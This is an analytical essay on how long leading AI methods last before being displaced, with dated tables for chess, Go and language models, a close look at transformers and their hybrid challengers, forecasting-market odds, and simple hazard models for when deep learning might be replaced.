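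| Most leading systems no longer use it | 2020 (2020–2023) | not yet | 2017 (2016–2018) | not yet |
| **Gestation** | undefined | 22 years (1–23) | under 1 year (0–14) | 1 year (1–22) |
| **Takeover** | undefined | 3 years (2–4) | 2 years (0–3) | 2 years (0–3) |
| **Tenure** | 62 years (43–66) | at least 6 years | 9 years (7–11) | at least 9 years |

Hand-written evaluation has no first clear win because chess programs had no earlier method to beat. Its tenure falls to 43 years if counted from 1977, when brute-force search was already well established. The gestation of neural chess is 22 years if counted from NeuroChess, but only one year if counted from AlphaGo's combination of networks and search. For Go, the best estimate starts with the first deep networks that learned to predict experts' moves, and the early date is that of the small networks of the 1990s.

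The table tracks how programs evaluate positions, because that is what changed. Alpha-beta search has been standard in chess for at least 49 years and Monte Carlo tree search in Go for about 18, and both are still standard.

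## Transformers: a fast takeover and an unfinished tenure

The transformer displaced recurrent networks from language processing within about two years of its publication in June 2017. Recurrent networks had led for only about four years, while the transformer has led for at least seven and still does. However, some leading models of 2026 have replaced most of their full-attention layers with layers that work more like a recurrent network, so it is getting harder to say what would count as the end of the transformer's lead.

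### From step-by-step memory to attention

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time. After each word it updates a fixed-size list of numbers, which is its only record of what it has read. Early versions lost information quickly. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory (LSTM), a version that kept information longer.

In its usual form, an LSTM calculates a few numbers between 0 and 1, called gates, for each number in its memory. One gate sets how much of the old value to keep, and another sets how much of a new value to add. If the old value is 2, the new one is 1, and the gates are 0.9 and 0.5, the memory becomes 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.3. If the first gate stays at 0.99, about 60% of the original value remains after fifty words, compared with only 8% if it stays at 0.95.

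LSTMs were little used in language processing until about 2014, when researchers had the graphics cards and data to train large ones. Sutskever and colleagues used an LSTM for translation, as did Google in the system it put online in 2016.

Attention began as an addition to recurrent translation networks. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, dropped the recurrence and kept the attention. In an LLM of this design, each word has a query, a key and a value, which are three lists of numbers that the network calculates from it. To process a word, each attention layer does the following:

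1. It compares the word's query with the key of every word up to that point, which gives one score per word.
2. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.
3. It takes the average of the values, using those weights.

After "The keys that Maria left on the table", the next word should be "were", not "was", because the subject is "keys". An LSTM has to carry the plural through six more words. A transformer can give "keys" a high weight directly, even if the word were 500 positions back.

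The transformer's larger advantage was faster training. An LSTM can't process word 1,000 until it has finished word 999, because its gates depend on the memory left by the previous word. Within a layer, a transformer doesn't have to wait for earlier words, and the whole text is already available during training, so a graphics card can work on all 1,000 positions at once. But a transformer needs much more computation for long texts, and when it generates text it has to store the keys and values of every earlier word, while an LSTM's memory stays the same size.

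Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech was maintaining an open-source translation program when the transformer appeared. He recalls in Potts's *Podcast episode* (2022) that it was "obviously useful right away" for translation, but he doesn't think he could have foreseen how important it would become elsewhere. Google's released code was hard for outsiders to read, so Rush wrote *The Annotated Transformer*, which explains the paper alongside working code. In 2018 two transformers, OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT, set records on many other language tests, and by about 2019 most leading language systems used the design.

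### How much computation the change saved

One way to measure a new method is by how much more computation the old one would need to match it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated this for the transformer from more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023. Its statistical model gave every transformer the same proportional advantage. The best estimate was that older methods needed 7.2 times as much computation to match a transformer, with a 95% range of 3.3 to 45.7. That equals about two years of ordinary progress in training methods at the pace the paper measured.

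Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 recurrent network on English–French translation with 61 times less computation. That figure also includes three years of other improvements.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a better reason why estimates disagree: the saving depends on the size of the model. They trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of small sizes, up to 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a lenient level of accuracy and 29 times as much for a stricter one. Their trend gives a ratio of about 77 at the computing budgets of 2017 and 352 at those of 2023.

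The gap grows because the transformer improves faster with computation than the LSTM does. For both, the avoidable part of the error is proportional to C<sup>−α</sup>, where C is the amount of computation, but α is larger for the transformer. If α were 0.10 for the transformer and 0.09 for the LSTM, halving the avoidable error would take about 1,000 times as much computation for the transformer (2<sup>1/0.10</sup>) and about 2,200 times as much for the LSTM (2<sup>1/0.09</sup>). Each halving would therefore roughly double the ratio of the computation the LSTM needs to the computation the transformer needs.

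The figure of 352 is extrapolated from much smaller models, and a small error in either α would change it a lot. Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on how to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. They tested only a plain one-layer LSTM, not later variants. I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

Later refinements to the transformer did little by comparison. Those that Gundlach and colleagues tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten in total, and the gain didn't grow with scale. In 2022, while preparing a talk on what had changed about transformers in five years, Rush concluded that nothing important about the core design had changed and that the code would still look much as it did in 2017.

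Scale also affects how soon anyone can recognise a successor. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that pays off only in large models may look unremarkable in small ones, or even worse than the existing method. Ho and colleagues note that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales. A successor to the transformer could therefore already exist but remain unrecognised because nobody has paid for a large enough test.

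### The challengers

Some people who depend on the transformer expect a successor. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, betting on a new architecture that will be "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". Altman did not give a date.

Most current challengers try to recover the fixed-size memory of a recurrent network without its slow training. Ordinary attention has to keep every key because it rescales the scores of all the words together for each new query. One approach, linear attention, skips that rescaling, so its output is the sum of (q · k<sub>i</sub>) v<sub>i</sub> over the earlier words, where q is the current query and k<sub>i</sub> and v<sub>i</sub> are word i's key and value. This sum equals q multiplied by a single table of numbers, built by adding up the product of each word's key and value. The network can update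 the table after each word and then discard that word's key and value. Newer versions also erase what the table already holds under a similar key before writing to it.

State-space models reach a similar place from the mathematics of systems that change over time. The best known is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, give the core of its second version as

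H<sub>t</sub> = a<sub>t</sub> H<sub>t−1</sub> + b<sub>t</sub> u<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup>  and  r<sub>t</sub> = H<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup> c<sub>t</sub>

Here H is the memory, u is the new input and r is the output. The factor a fades the old contents, b sets where the input goes, and c sets what the network reads out. Following one earlier word i through these equations gives its contribution to the output at position t:

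(c<sub>t</sub> · b<sub>i</sub>) × (a<sub>i+1</sub> × … × a<sub>t</sub>) × u<sub>i</sub>

This looks a lot like attention, with c as the query, b as the key and u as the value, except that earlier words fade. If a is always 0.9, a word twenty positions back keeps 12% of its strength. Mamba calculates a, b and c from the layer's input and not from its previous memory, so unlike an LSTM it can process many positions together in training.

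The drawback is that a fixed-size memory can't store every word separately. A model of this kind may follow the general meaning of a long contract but fail to repeat an account number from page three. According to Tan and colleagues, earlier work showed that a good average score at predicting text can hide large differences in this kind of recall.

Developers have mostly responded by mixing attention and recurrent layers in the same model. Jamba, from 2024, has roughly one full-attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, cited in *HydraHead* (2026), is also a Mamba-transformer hybrid. The recurrent part has become almost interchangeable. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) describes an experiment on a 31.6-billion-parameter model in the style of the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano that kept the full-attention layers fixed and changed only the type of recurrent layer.

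The largest example is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi (2026) announced it as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts 69 layers of linear attention and 24 of full attention. K3.1 Pro, which succeeded it in November 2026, keeps the 69 linear layers but makes the other 24 sparse, so that each query attends to at most 2,048 earlier positions instead of all of them. Raschka also lists GLM-5.3-Flash, from another Chinese developer, as a hybrid.

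Hybrids keep some ordinary attention layers because these do a different job from the linear layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that the ordinary attention layers look up information, while the linear layers help build the query that determines what gets looked up.

Tan and colleagues compared 11 of the strongest open models and traced 59 releases from 14 families up to September 2026. They found that designs remain varied and hybrids are becoming more common, but the leading models still use direct lookup of earlier words. They chose the models themselves and did not weight them by use. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude don't publish comparable details about their designs, so the inventory doesn't show what the strongest closed models use.

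Developers can convert a trained transformer into a hybrid instead of training one from scratch. In one method that Tan and colleagues describe, engineers replace full attention with linear attention in a copy of the transformer and train the copy to imitate the original. They then restore full attention one layer at a time and keep it in the layers where it brings the copy closest to the original. If a successor can reuse most of a trained model in this way, it could replace the transformer cheaply as well as quickly.

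Diffusion language models, another challenger, start with masked or scrambled text and improve many positions over several passes, instead of writing from left to right. They often still use a transformer but change how it is trained and the order in which it writes. None of the 2026 models named above is a diffusion model.

So far, transformers have incorporated rival methods, much as Stockfish incorporated the neural network. None of the leading models in the sources above relies on recurrent layers alone.

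### The wager between Frankle and Rush

Two researchers have an open bet on whether "a Transformer-like model will continue to hold the state-of-the-art position" on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027, according to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*. Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, bet that it would, and Rush bet that it would not.

Rush took his side partly because an early state-space model called S4 was doing well and he wanted to believe that a small laboratory could still come up with something new. By October 2022 he expected to lose. He told Potts that training a very large model takes years of planning, so developers avoid risky changes. He added that chip makers would design chips for the transformer because it works, which would make alternatives even harder to explore.

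Forecasts of the outcome vary widely. Metaculus collects forecasts, without bets, on much the same proposition in *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024). Manifold's users bet play money on the wager itself.

| When | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 72% | |
| August 2025 | 92% | 56% |
| Late 2025 | 98% | |
| April 2026 | | 64% |

The Metaculus question, by users will_aldred and elifland, had only 13 forecasters at the time of the first figure and 19 by the last. At another point in 2025, Metaculus also showed 90%, from 16 forecasters.

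Some of the rise on Metaculus happened because a rival had less time left to displace transformers. If the yearly chance of displacement had stayed the same, the forecast would still have risen from 72% in October 2024 to about 84% by late 2025. The rest of the rise reflects either growing confidence or the views of a few new forecasters.

Differences in date don't explain the gap between the platforms, because it was 36 points in August 2025, when Manifold stood at 56%. (The Metaculus figure for that month appears beside Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), a similar question about December 2025 that stood at 90% with 65 forecasters.) Impatience doesn't explain it well either, because anyone who bought "yes" on Manifold at 64% in April 2026 would make a profit of 56% within nine months if Frankle won. Few people bought, which suggests that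 hardly anyone was watching the market or that traders were unsure how the two men would rule.

The probability was also low on another Manifold market, *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, which stood at 15% in April 2026 even though it allowed an extra year. However, that market resolves to yes only if transformers lose their dominance in most of several fields, and it had very little trading.

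The rulings could matter because "Transformer-like" has no agreed test. A Manifold user asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each word, and reported that they count as Transformer-like if the parts are transformers. When Potts asked whether any model with the transformer's kind of attention would lose Rush the bet, Rush said they would have to figure it out. He was also unsure about a diffusion model made of transformer blocks.

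Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* has a stricter definition. Attention layers must do most of the work of combining information from different positions, but linear attention counts as attention. Whether a hybrid passes depends on the test, if we count layers as a rough measure of that work:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Jamba |
|---|---|---|
| Has some full attention | passes | passes |
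| Mostly attention, including linear | passes | fails |
| Mostly full attention | fails | fails |

Even the middle test depends on how a component is classified. Moonshot calls the main component of K3 an attention mechanism, while *Gated DeltaNet-2* lists the same component among recurrent layers, next to Mamba-2.

A hybrid would probably count as a win for Frankle, because the proposition uses the term "Transformer-like" and Rush made the bet hoping for a qualitatively different design. In that case, the 98% is more accurate than the 64%. But a win for Frankle would not show that the 2017 design had survived unchanged.

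### Was reasoning training a new paradigm?

The biggest changes to LLMs since 2020 have arguably been in training rather than in the network's design. Training on human feedback became prominent in 2022. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second network to predict which they will prefer, then adjusts the LLM so that its answers score higher with that network. This helped turn a program that continued any text into one that answered questions.

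Reinforcement learning for reasoning followed in 2024, with OpenAI's o1. The developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, and rewards correct attempts. In a simple version, the model might try a maths problem sixteen times and get it right four times, for an average score of 0.25. Training then makes each correct attempt more likely, because it scored 0.75 above the average, and each wrong one less likely, because it scored 0.25 below. Over many problems, the model tends to write longer chains of intermediate steps, because those more often lead to a correct answer.

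The move to reasoning models is arguably a new paradigm. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that it was worth as much as ten times more computation in pretraining, the initial training on text. That is slightly more than the 7.2 times that Ho and colleagues estimate for the transformer, although reasoning models also cost much more to run. Researchers' priorities may have changed too. One Manifold trader gave up a bet against the transformer because they believed researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

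The case against counting this as a replacement is that developers still pretrain a large network, usually a transformer or a hybrid, on text before adding the new stages. The reasoning stage also depends on pretraining, which makes some of the model's attempts at a problem succeed. If all sixteen attempts fail, they all score the same as the average and the model learns nothing from them.

We have so far counted a method as replaced only when a successor displaces it, so both kinds of training were additions. Counting them as replacements would end the tenure of pretraining on its own in 2022 and that of human feedback in 2024, even though developers still use pretraining and human feedback.

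Additions to a method can still matter a great deal when estimating when human-level AI will arrive. Someone who claimed in 2020 that predicting text would never be enough for hard mathematics had a point, since the best results came after developers added reinforcement learning. But they would have been wrong to expect those results to take ten to thirty years. This example doesn't show whether more additions of this kind could lead to human-level AI.

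### The four dates

The dates are for language processing only. The range for the recurrent core idea starts with Jeffrey Elman's simple recurrent network of 1990, and the range for the transformer's core idea starts with the attention mechanism of 2014. Most leading translation systems adopted recurrent networks later than leading systems for some other language tasks did, which is why the range for their adoption extends to 2017.

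| | Recurrent networks (LSTM) | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Core idea | 1997 (1990–1997) | 2017 (2014–2017) |
| First clear win | 2014 (2012–2014) | 2017 |
| Use in most leading systems | 2015 (2014–2017) | 2019 (2018–2020) |
| Most leading systems no longer use it | 2019 (2018–2020) | not yet |
| **Gestation** | 17 years (15–24) | under 1 year (0–3) |
| **Takeover** | 1 year (0–5) | 2 years (1–3) |
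| **Tenure** | 4 years (1–6) | at least 7 years |

"Not yet" is based on counting hybrids as transformers. If a transformer has to use full attention in most of its layers, Kimi K3 is not one, and the transformer's tenure among open models may be close to its end.

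## The six cases compared

The six cases contain fifteen methods, because most of the fields changed method more than once. The table gives the best estimate of how many years each method lasted, with the reasonable range in brackets.

| Field | Method | Gestation | Takeover | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | Expert systems | 15 (5–16) | 3 (1–5) | 7 (2–13) |
| Speech | Hidden Markov models (HMMs) | 1 (0–15) | 11 (0–15) | 31 (25–38) |
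| Speech | Deep networks inside HMMs | 21 (19–21) | 2 (1–5) | part of the 31 |
| Translation | Rules | – | – | 53 (34–55) |
| Translation | Statistics | 12 (10–17) | 5 (0–9) | 10 (7–14) |
| Translation | Dedicated neural networks | 2 (1–19) | 1 (0–3) | 8 (6–10) |
| Translation | LLMs | 5 (3–6) | 1 (0–3) | at least 1 |
| Images | Hand-designed features | – | – | 8 (up to 15) |
| Images | Deep networks | 23 (22–42) | 1 (1–3) | at least 13 |
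| Chess | Hand-written evaluation | – | – | 62 (43–66) |
| Chess | Neural evaluation | 22 (1–23) | 3 (2–4) | at least 6 |
| Go | Monte Carlo play-outs | under 1 (0–14) | 2 (0–3) | 9 (7–11) |
| Go | Neural networks | 1 (1–22) | 2 (0–3) | at least 9 |
| Language | Recurrent networks | 17 (15–24) | 1 (0–5) | 4 (1–6) |
| Language | Transformers | under 1 (0–3) | 2 (1–3) | at least 7 |

A dash means that a method had no earlier machine method to beat or, for hand-designed image features, that its early history is too uncertain to date.

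### Which durations last ten to thirty years?

The tenures fit the rule of thumb of ten to thirty years badly. Of the nine that have ended, only statistical translation's, at exactly ten years, falls in that range. Five methods led for four to nine years, and three led for 31 to 62. A second tenure fits if the one in speech is counted as ending when neural networks replaced Gaussian mixtures, which shortens it from 31 years to 26. Choosing other dates within the date ranges can make six of the nine fit, but five of those six would still have lasted fifteen years or less.

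Takeovers are short, as expected. Ten of the twelve took three years or less, and only the HMM takeover, which began in the 1970s, took more than five.

Gestations vary, but only half of the twelve are long, at 12 to 23 years. The other six took five years or less. The count depends on which publication is credited with the idea. For neural networks in Go, the gestation is either 1 year or 22 depending on that choice. Under other such choices, between three and ten of the twelve gestations last ten to thirty years.

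The rule fits best when a method's lifespan is counted from the publication of its idea until most leading systems dropped it. By this count, six of the nine methods that have been dropped lasted 11 to 27 years (counting hand-designed image features from 1999), and the others lasted 43, 58 and 70. This may be what people mean by going through a paradigm. But the same count starts in 2017 for the transformer and in 1989 for deep networks for images, so the rule gives no reason to count another ten to thirty years from today.

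### How many independent events?

Counting rows makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because deep learning alone ended five of the nine tenures:

| Method | Became standard | Lost its lead |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written evaluation in chess | 1958 | 2020 |
| Gaussian mixtures in speech | 1987 | 2013 |
| Hand-designed features for images | 2005 | 2013 |
| Statistical translation | 2007 | 2017 |
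| Monte Carlo play-outs in Go | 2008 | 2017 |

The starting dates span fifty years, but the end dates span only seven. These tenures therefore differ mainly because some methods had been in use much longer than others when deep learning arrived. This makes them weak evidence of how long a method lasts before something better replaces it.

Some of the same people were involved too. Hinton worked on both the speech networks and AlexNet, and Sutskever went from AlexNet to one of the first neural translation systems. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats the whole change as one shift. It describes AlexNet as the accepted starting point and counts 2013 as the first year. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Koch and Peterson name several methods that faded rapidly after the deep learning boom of about 2014, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines.

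Because several rows share a cause, one piece of luck can also change them together. The researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, and might not have done so even by 2023. Several tenures would then have been longer.

The gestations are linked in the same way. Four of the six long gestations were for neural networks (in speech, images, chess and language) that were held back until much the same improvements in computing arrived. Neural translation, the deep networks for Go and the transformer came after those improvements, and their gestations were two years or less.

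The earlier change from hand-written rules to statistics also had common causes. IBM's group pioneered it in speech and translation. DARPA made its research teams compete on shared tasks, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits this policy with fostering the move from symbolic AI to machine learning. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts how academic researchers adopted a similar practice after a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of standard datasets online. This change was much less synchronised than the one to deep learning, as speech recognition had switched by about 1987 and translation only by 2007.

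The transformer and the LLMs built on it ended the remaining two tenures, those of recurrent networks and dedicated translation systems. The nine endings therefore came from about three events, or four if the collapse of expert systems is counted separately because no rival caused it. The first endings in the three events came in 1990, 2013 and 2019, so the gaps between them are 23 and 6 years. Two gaps are too few to establish a rule, and adding dates from more fields would not help much if the fields change together.

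### Missing failures and unfinished tenures

The table includes only methods that eventually led their field, so it omits capsule networks, which have not displaced convolutional networks, and the many ideas that were never seriously tested. A table made in 2005 would also have omitted convolutional networks, even though they were already 16 years old.

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), a study of 80,814 papers from five leading conferences, gives some evidence on how often promising ideas fail. Among the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022, Khanbayov and Kurban flagged 71 that were new, growing fast, and present at three or more of the conferences. Only 19 of these tripled their yearly number of papers by 2025. One of the 52 that fell short was federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting everyone's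 data in one place. Its yearly number of papers peaked at 2.5 times the 2022 level.

The test was fairly lenient. The conferences published 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic could nearly pass by keeping its share of papers. Becoming a field's dominant method is much harder than tripling a paper count, so would-be successors probably fail more often than these topics did.

The gestation column therefore shows how long successful ideas took to succeed, so it is too optimistic as a guide for any one idea today. This is less of a problem when forecasting a whole field, because only one of the field's ideas has to succeed.

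Five tenures in the table are unfinished (right-censored), and leaving them out biases the results the other way, towards short tenures. A median of completed tenures excludes deep networks for images, for example, which have already led for longer than six of the nine methods whose tenures are over. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard correction, counts an unfinished tenure as a survivor up to its present age and drops it from the comparison after that. This raises the median only from nine years to ten, but it raises the estimated share of methods that last more than ten years from 33% to 45%. Those percentages are rough, since Kaplan–Meier assumes that the cases are independent.

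The choice of definitions can change the figures even more. For example, if LLMs count as part of neural translation, two rows of the table become a single unfinished tenure of at least nine years.

*Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines a paradigm much more narrowly, as a general way of setting up a language task. Switching from a model that chooses from a list of labels to one that fills in a blank counts as a paradigm shift. The paper concludes from work published between 2012 and 2021 that such shifts became more frequent, especially after pre-trained language models arrived. Under a definition this narrow, almost every paradigm will last only a few years.

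### Measuring the changes from publications

The dates in the table involve a good deal of judgement. Several researchers have tried to avoid this by counting papers or citations, but they still had to choose what to count.

In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) compared two broad schools of AI, the symbolic school and the "connectionist" school, which works on neural networks. They searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and found 65,522 symbolic publications with terms such as "expert system", "Lisp" and "theorem prover", and 106,278 connectionist ones with terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning". They then compared how many cited publications each school had, adjusting for the size of the database. The symbolic school led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and the connectionist school has led since the mid-1990s.

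That gives symbolic AI a lead of a little over 25 years, well within the rule. But the lead is long because the search terms combine game search, theorem proving and expert systems, and expert systems alone led for about seven years. Funding may also have lengthened it. Cardon and colleagues report that a small group at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI research money given out by the Pentagon's research agency and the US Air Force between 1964 and 1974.

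Their result for the 1990s conflicts with their interviews. Neural networks led in citations from the mid-1990s, but a computer vision researcher they interviewed said the networks went through "a colossal winter" in that period. Support became rare between 1995 and 2007, and conferences rejected papers on neural networks. When a major machine learning conference turned the group down in 2007, its members organised their own event and drove participants to it.

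One possible explanation is that the lists of search terms Cardon and colleagues published with their graph do not include support vector machines on either side. Neural networks could therefore gain on symbolic AI in the graph while losing to the method that most of their competitors used. The graph also seems to place each cited work at its publication date, even if the citation came much later. If so, the success of deep learning after 2012 would make the neural networks of the 1990s look more influential than they were at the time.

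Hao used a simpler method. She downloaded the abstracts of all 16,625 papers in the AI section of arXiv, an open online archive, up to November 2018, and tracked how often particular words appeared. She found three shifts:

- By the early 2000s, researchers had moved from rule-based systems to machine learning. Among the 100 most common words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" were among those that declined most, while "data", "network" and "performance" were among those that grew most.
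- Neural networks became much more popular from the early 2010s, after the ImageNet result.
- Reinforcement learning grew quickly in the last few years of the data, which Hao connects with AlphaGo's victory of October 2015.

The date of the first shift is about a decade later than 1990, the best estimate for the end of expert systems. Both dates can be right, because some academics kept publishing about logic and rules after the companies that sold expert systems had failed. Hao points out that the archive's AI section goes back only to 1993 and contains a fraction of each year's work. It therefore can't show the rise of expert systems and may miss part of their fall.

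Recent paper counts support the idea that takeovers are fast. According to Khanbayov and Kurban, major topics typically stay marginal for years and then surge within one to three years. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had keywords about language models. That number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, about 19% of that year's total. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025.

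Khanbayov and Kurban contrast these surges with reinforcement learning, which grew steadily from 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025. Most of that growth came from the conferences getting bigger, because its share of papers rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%.

However, a surge in papers can come well after the change in method. Most leading language systems were transformers by about 2019, four years before papers on language models took off. Paper counts seem better at showing that researchers switch quickly than at showing when the leading systems switched.

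### One method per decade?

Hao's article also contains the neatest version of the claim that AI replaces its methods on a regular schedule. Drawing on Pedro Domingos, it gives each decade a different technique:

| Decade | Dominant technique |
|---|---|
| Late 1950s and 1960s | Neural networks |
| 1970s | Symbolic approaches |
| 1980s | Knowledge-based (expert) systems |
| 1990s | Bayesian networks |
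| 2000s | Support vector machines |
| 2010s | Neural networks |

The list matches the dated cases only in part. The entries for the 1980s and 2010s fit well. The 1990s entry, Bayesian networks, fits speech, which used HMMs, technically a simple kind of Bayesian network. But in that decade translation still used rules and chess used hand-written evaluation. Support vector machines led image recognition for about half of the 2000s but never led speech, translation or Go. Hao's own data show "steady competition" between the main learning methods through the 1990s and 2000s, which is hard to reconcile with one method dominating each decade.

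Domingos said in 2019 that the 2020s should be no different, which Hao took to mean that the era of deep learning might soon end. Because he said this before the decade began, we can use the 2020s to test a pattern drawn from earlier decades.

By late 2026, every current method in the comparison table was a neural network. *From inference to prediction* (2026) finds that deep learning and AI have grown faster than overall scientific output since 2015 in all four broad domains it studied. Research topics have changed a lot, but mostly within deep learning. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, describes a move from model architecture towards reasoning and interaction.

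No rival was close in the paper counts either. State-space models, one of the main challengers to the transformer, accounted for 42 of the 19,800 papers that Khanbayov and Kurban counted for 2025. They are also neural networks. Even MIT Technology Review, which published Hao's study, has changed its expectations. According to TechTarget, the magazine's 2026 list of what matters in AI suggests that LLMs may be followed by "LLMs+", or more LLMs.

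The pattern of a different technique for each decade has already failed, because deep learning led for most of the 2010s and would have led for most of the 2020s even if it were replaced in 2027. Domingos could reply that the decade isn't over and deep learning could still lose its lead. Recent takeovers took one to three years, so a method that first beat deep learning in 2027 could be in most leading systems before 2030. He has proposed a candidate himself, tensor logic, which *Tensor Logic Unifies AI Paradigms* presents as a way to unify symbolic AI, deep learning, kernel machines (the family that includes support vector machines) and graphical models (the family that includes Bayesian networks).

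Another defence is that LLMs are the new method of the 2020s. The roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted in 2018 that the next big thing beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). He now counts LLMs as fulfilling that forecast, because people generally accepted them as the next big thing in 2023, though the key paper came out in 2017. By his account, about twenty years passed between good convolutional networks and the 2012 win, and another decade between that win and today's LLMs.

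Brooks was right that something big would arrive, but that doesn't support Domingos's list, which uses broader categories. The list puts both the single-layer perceptron of 1958 and the deep networks of the 2010s under one heading, "neural networks". LLMs belong there too, because an LLM resembles AlexNet much more than AlexNet resembles the perceptron. An LLM would count as new only if the list used finer divisions for the 2020s than for earlier decades.

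The 2020s may also differ from earlier decades for economic reasons. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* explains that when a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, research can narrow around it. Koch and Peterson argue that if researchers can publish in the best places only by setting records, improving a proven method is safer for their careers than trying a new one. Both effects would make today's leading methods last longer.

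Some people in the field do see cycles. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 language-processing researchers, who described recurring patterns as well as changes with no historical parallel, such as those in software and the use of benchmarks.

One failed prediction is weak evidence, and it counts against only the ten-year version of the rule. The ten-to-thirty-year version has not been contradicted because its range is so wide. Deep learning has dominated since about 2012, so it would fit this version if it lost its lead in any year from 2022 to 2042.

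## What the age of a method or of the field says about how long it has left

Most accounts date AI research from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which makes the field seventy years old. Deep learning has dominated it for only the last fourteen. Some people argue that today's methods are unlikely to last because the field is young, and young sciences often change their foundations. For example, chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston for most of the eighteenth century, then gave it up within about twenty years of Antoine Lavoisier's experiments with oxygen. AI may be at a similar stage, since researchers can build LLMs that improve predictably with size but don't agree on why the improvement is so regular.

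Human-level AI would not be late by the standards of other ambitious projects. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists eleven major scientific and technological advances that took a median of 75 years to complete. The list leaves out unfinished projects, so the typical project probably takes longer.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because deep learning's ideas are much older than its dominance. The perceptron dates from 1958, and backpropagation has been popular since 1986. Researchers spent decades on the main alternatives before deep networks became dominant, so deep networks are hardly the field's first guess.

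New methods also tend to keep much of what they replace, as Stockfish kept its search and the speech recognisers of 2012 kept their Markov models. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that human-level AI will very likely still use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning, because that seems a reasonable way to imitate the brain's learning on computer hardware. The comparison with the brain is loose, as he partly concedes. But if he is right, most of today's tools would stay in use even if the field's foundations changed.

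If young fields change their methods often, the youth of machine learning is a reason to expect that LLMs will be replaced soon, and to doubt that it will take thirty years. This weakens the argument that the field's youth means a long wait for human-level AI. The best reply is that a young field may need several more changes of method before it reaches human-level AI, which would lengthen the wait a great deal, as a calculation below shows.

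### A tenure starts when the method takes over

If methods last ten to thirty years before they are replaced, deep learning has at most sixteen years left, because it has already lasted fourteen. Someone who expects it to last another ten to thirty years from today is predicting a total of 24 to 44 years, which is a different rule.

The same goes for the transformer, which most leading language systems have used for about 7 years. If it lasts 10 to 30 years in total, it has about 3 to 23 years left.

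To turn a method's age into a probability of displacement, we need to assume how that risk changes as the method gets older. Here are three simple assumptions for deep learning at age fourteen, with illustrative numbers.

Deep learning has led for 14 years. If a leading method's tenure is equally likely to be any length from 10 to 30 years, deep learning is equally likely to lose its lead at any time in the next 16 years. The chance that it does so within five years is 5/16, or 31%, and the chance within ten years is 10/16, or 63%.

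**The risk is the same every year.** With a constant hazard rate of 1/20 per year, the average tenure is 20 years, the midpoint of the rule. A method of any age then has a 1 − e<sup>−t/20</sup> chance of being displaced within the next t years, which is 22% for five years and 39% for ten.

**The method is as likely as not to last as long again.** This is Lindy's law. For a method of age a, the chance of displacement within t years is

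P = t / (a + t)

With a = 14, that is 5/19, or 26%, for five years and 10/24, or 42%, for ten.

| Assumption | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Hazard rate now | Hazard rate in 10 years, if still in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely tenures | 31% | 63% | 6% | 17% |
| Constant risk | 22% | 39% | 5% | 5% |
| Lindy's law | 26% | 42% | 7% | 4% |

*The Lindy effect* (Cook, 2012) gives an example of each of the three patterns. People's risk of death rises as they get older, a radioactive atom's risk of decay stays constant, and Cook thinks a technology's risk of falling out of use declines with age.

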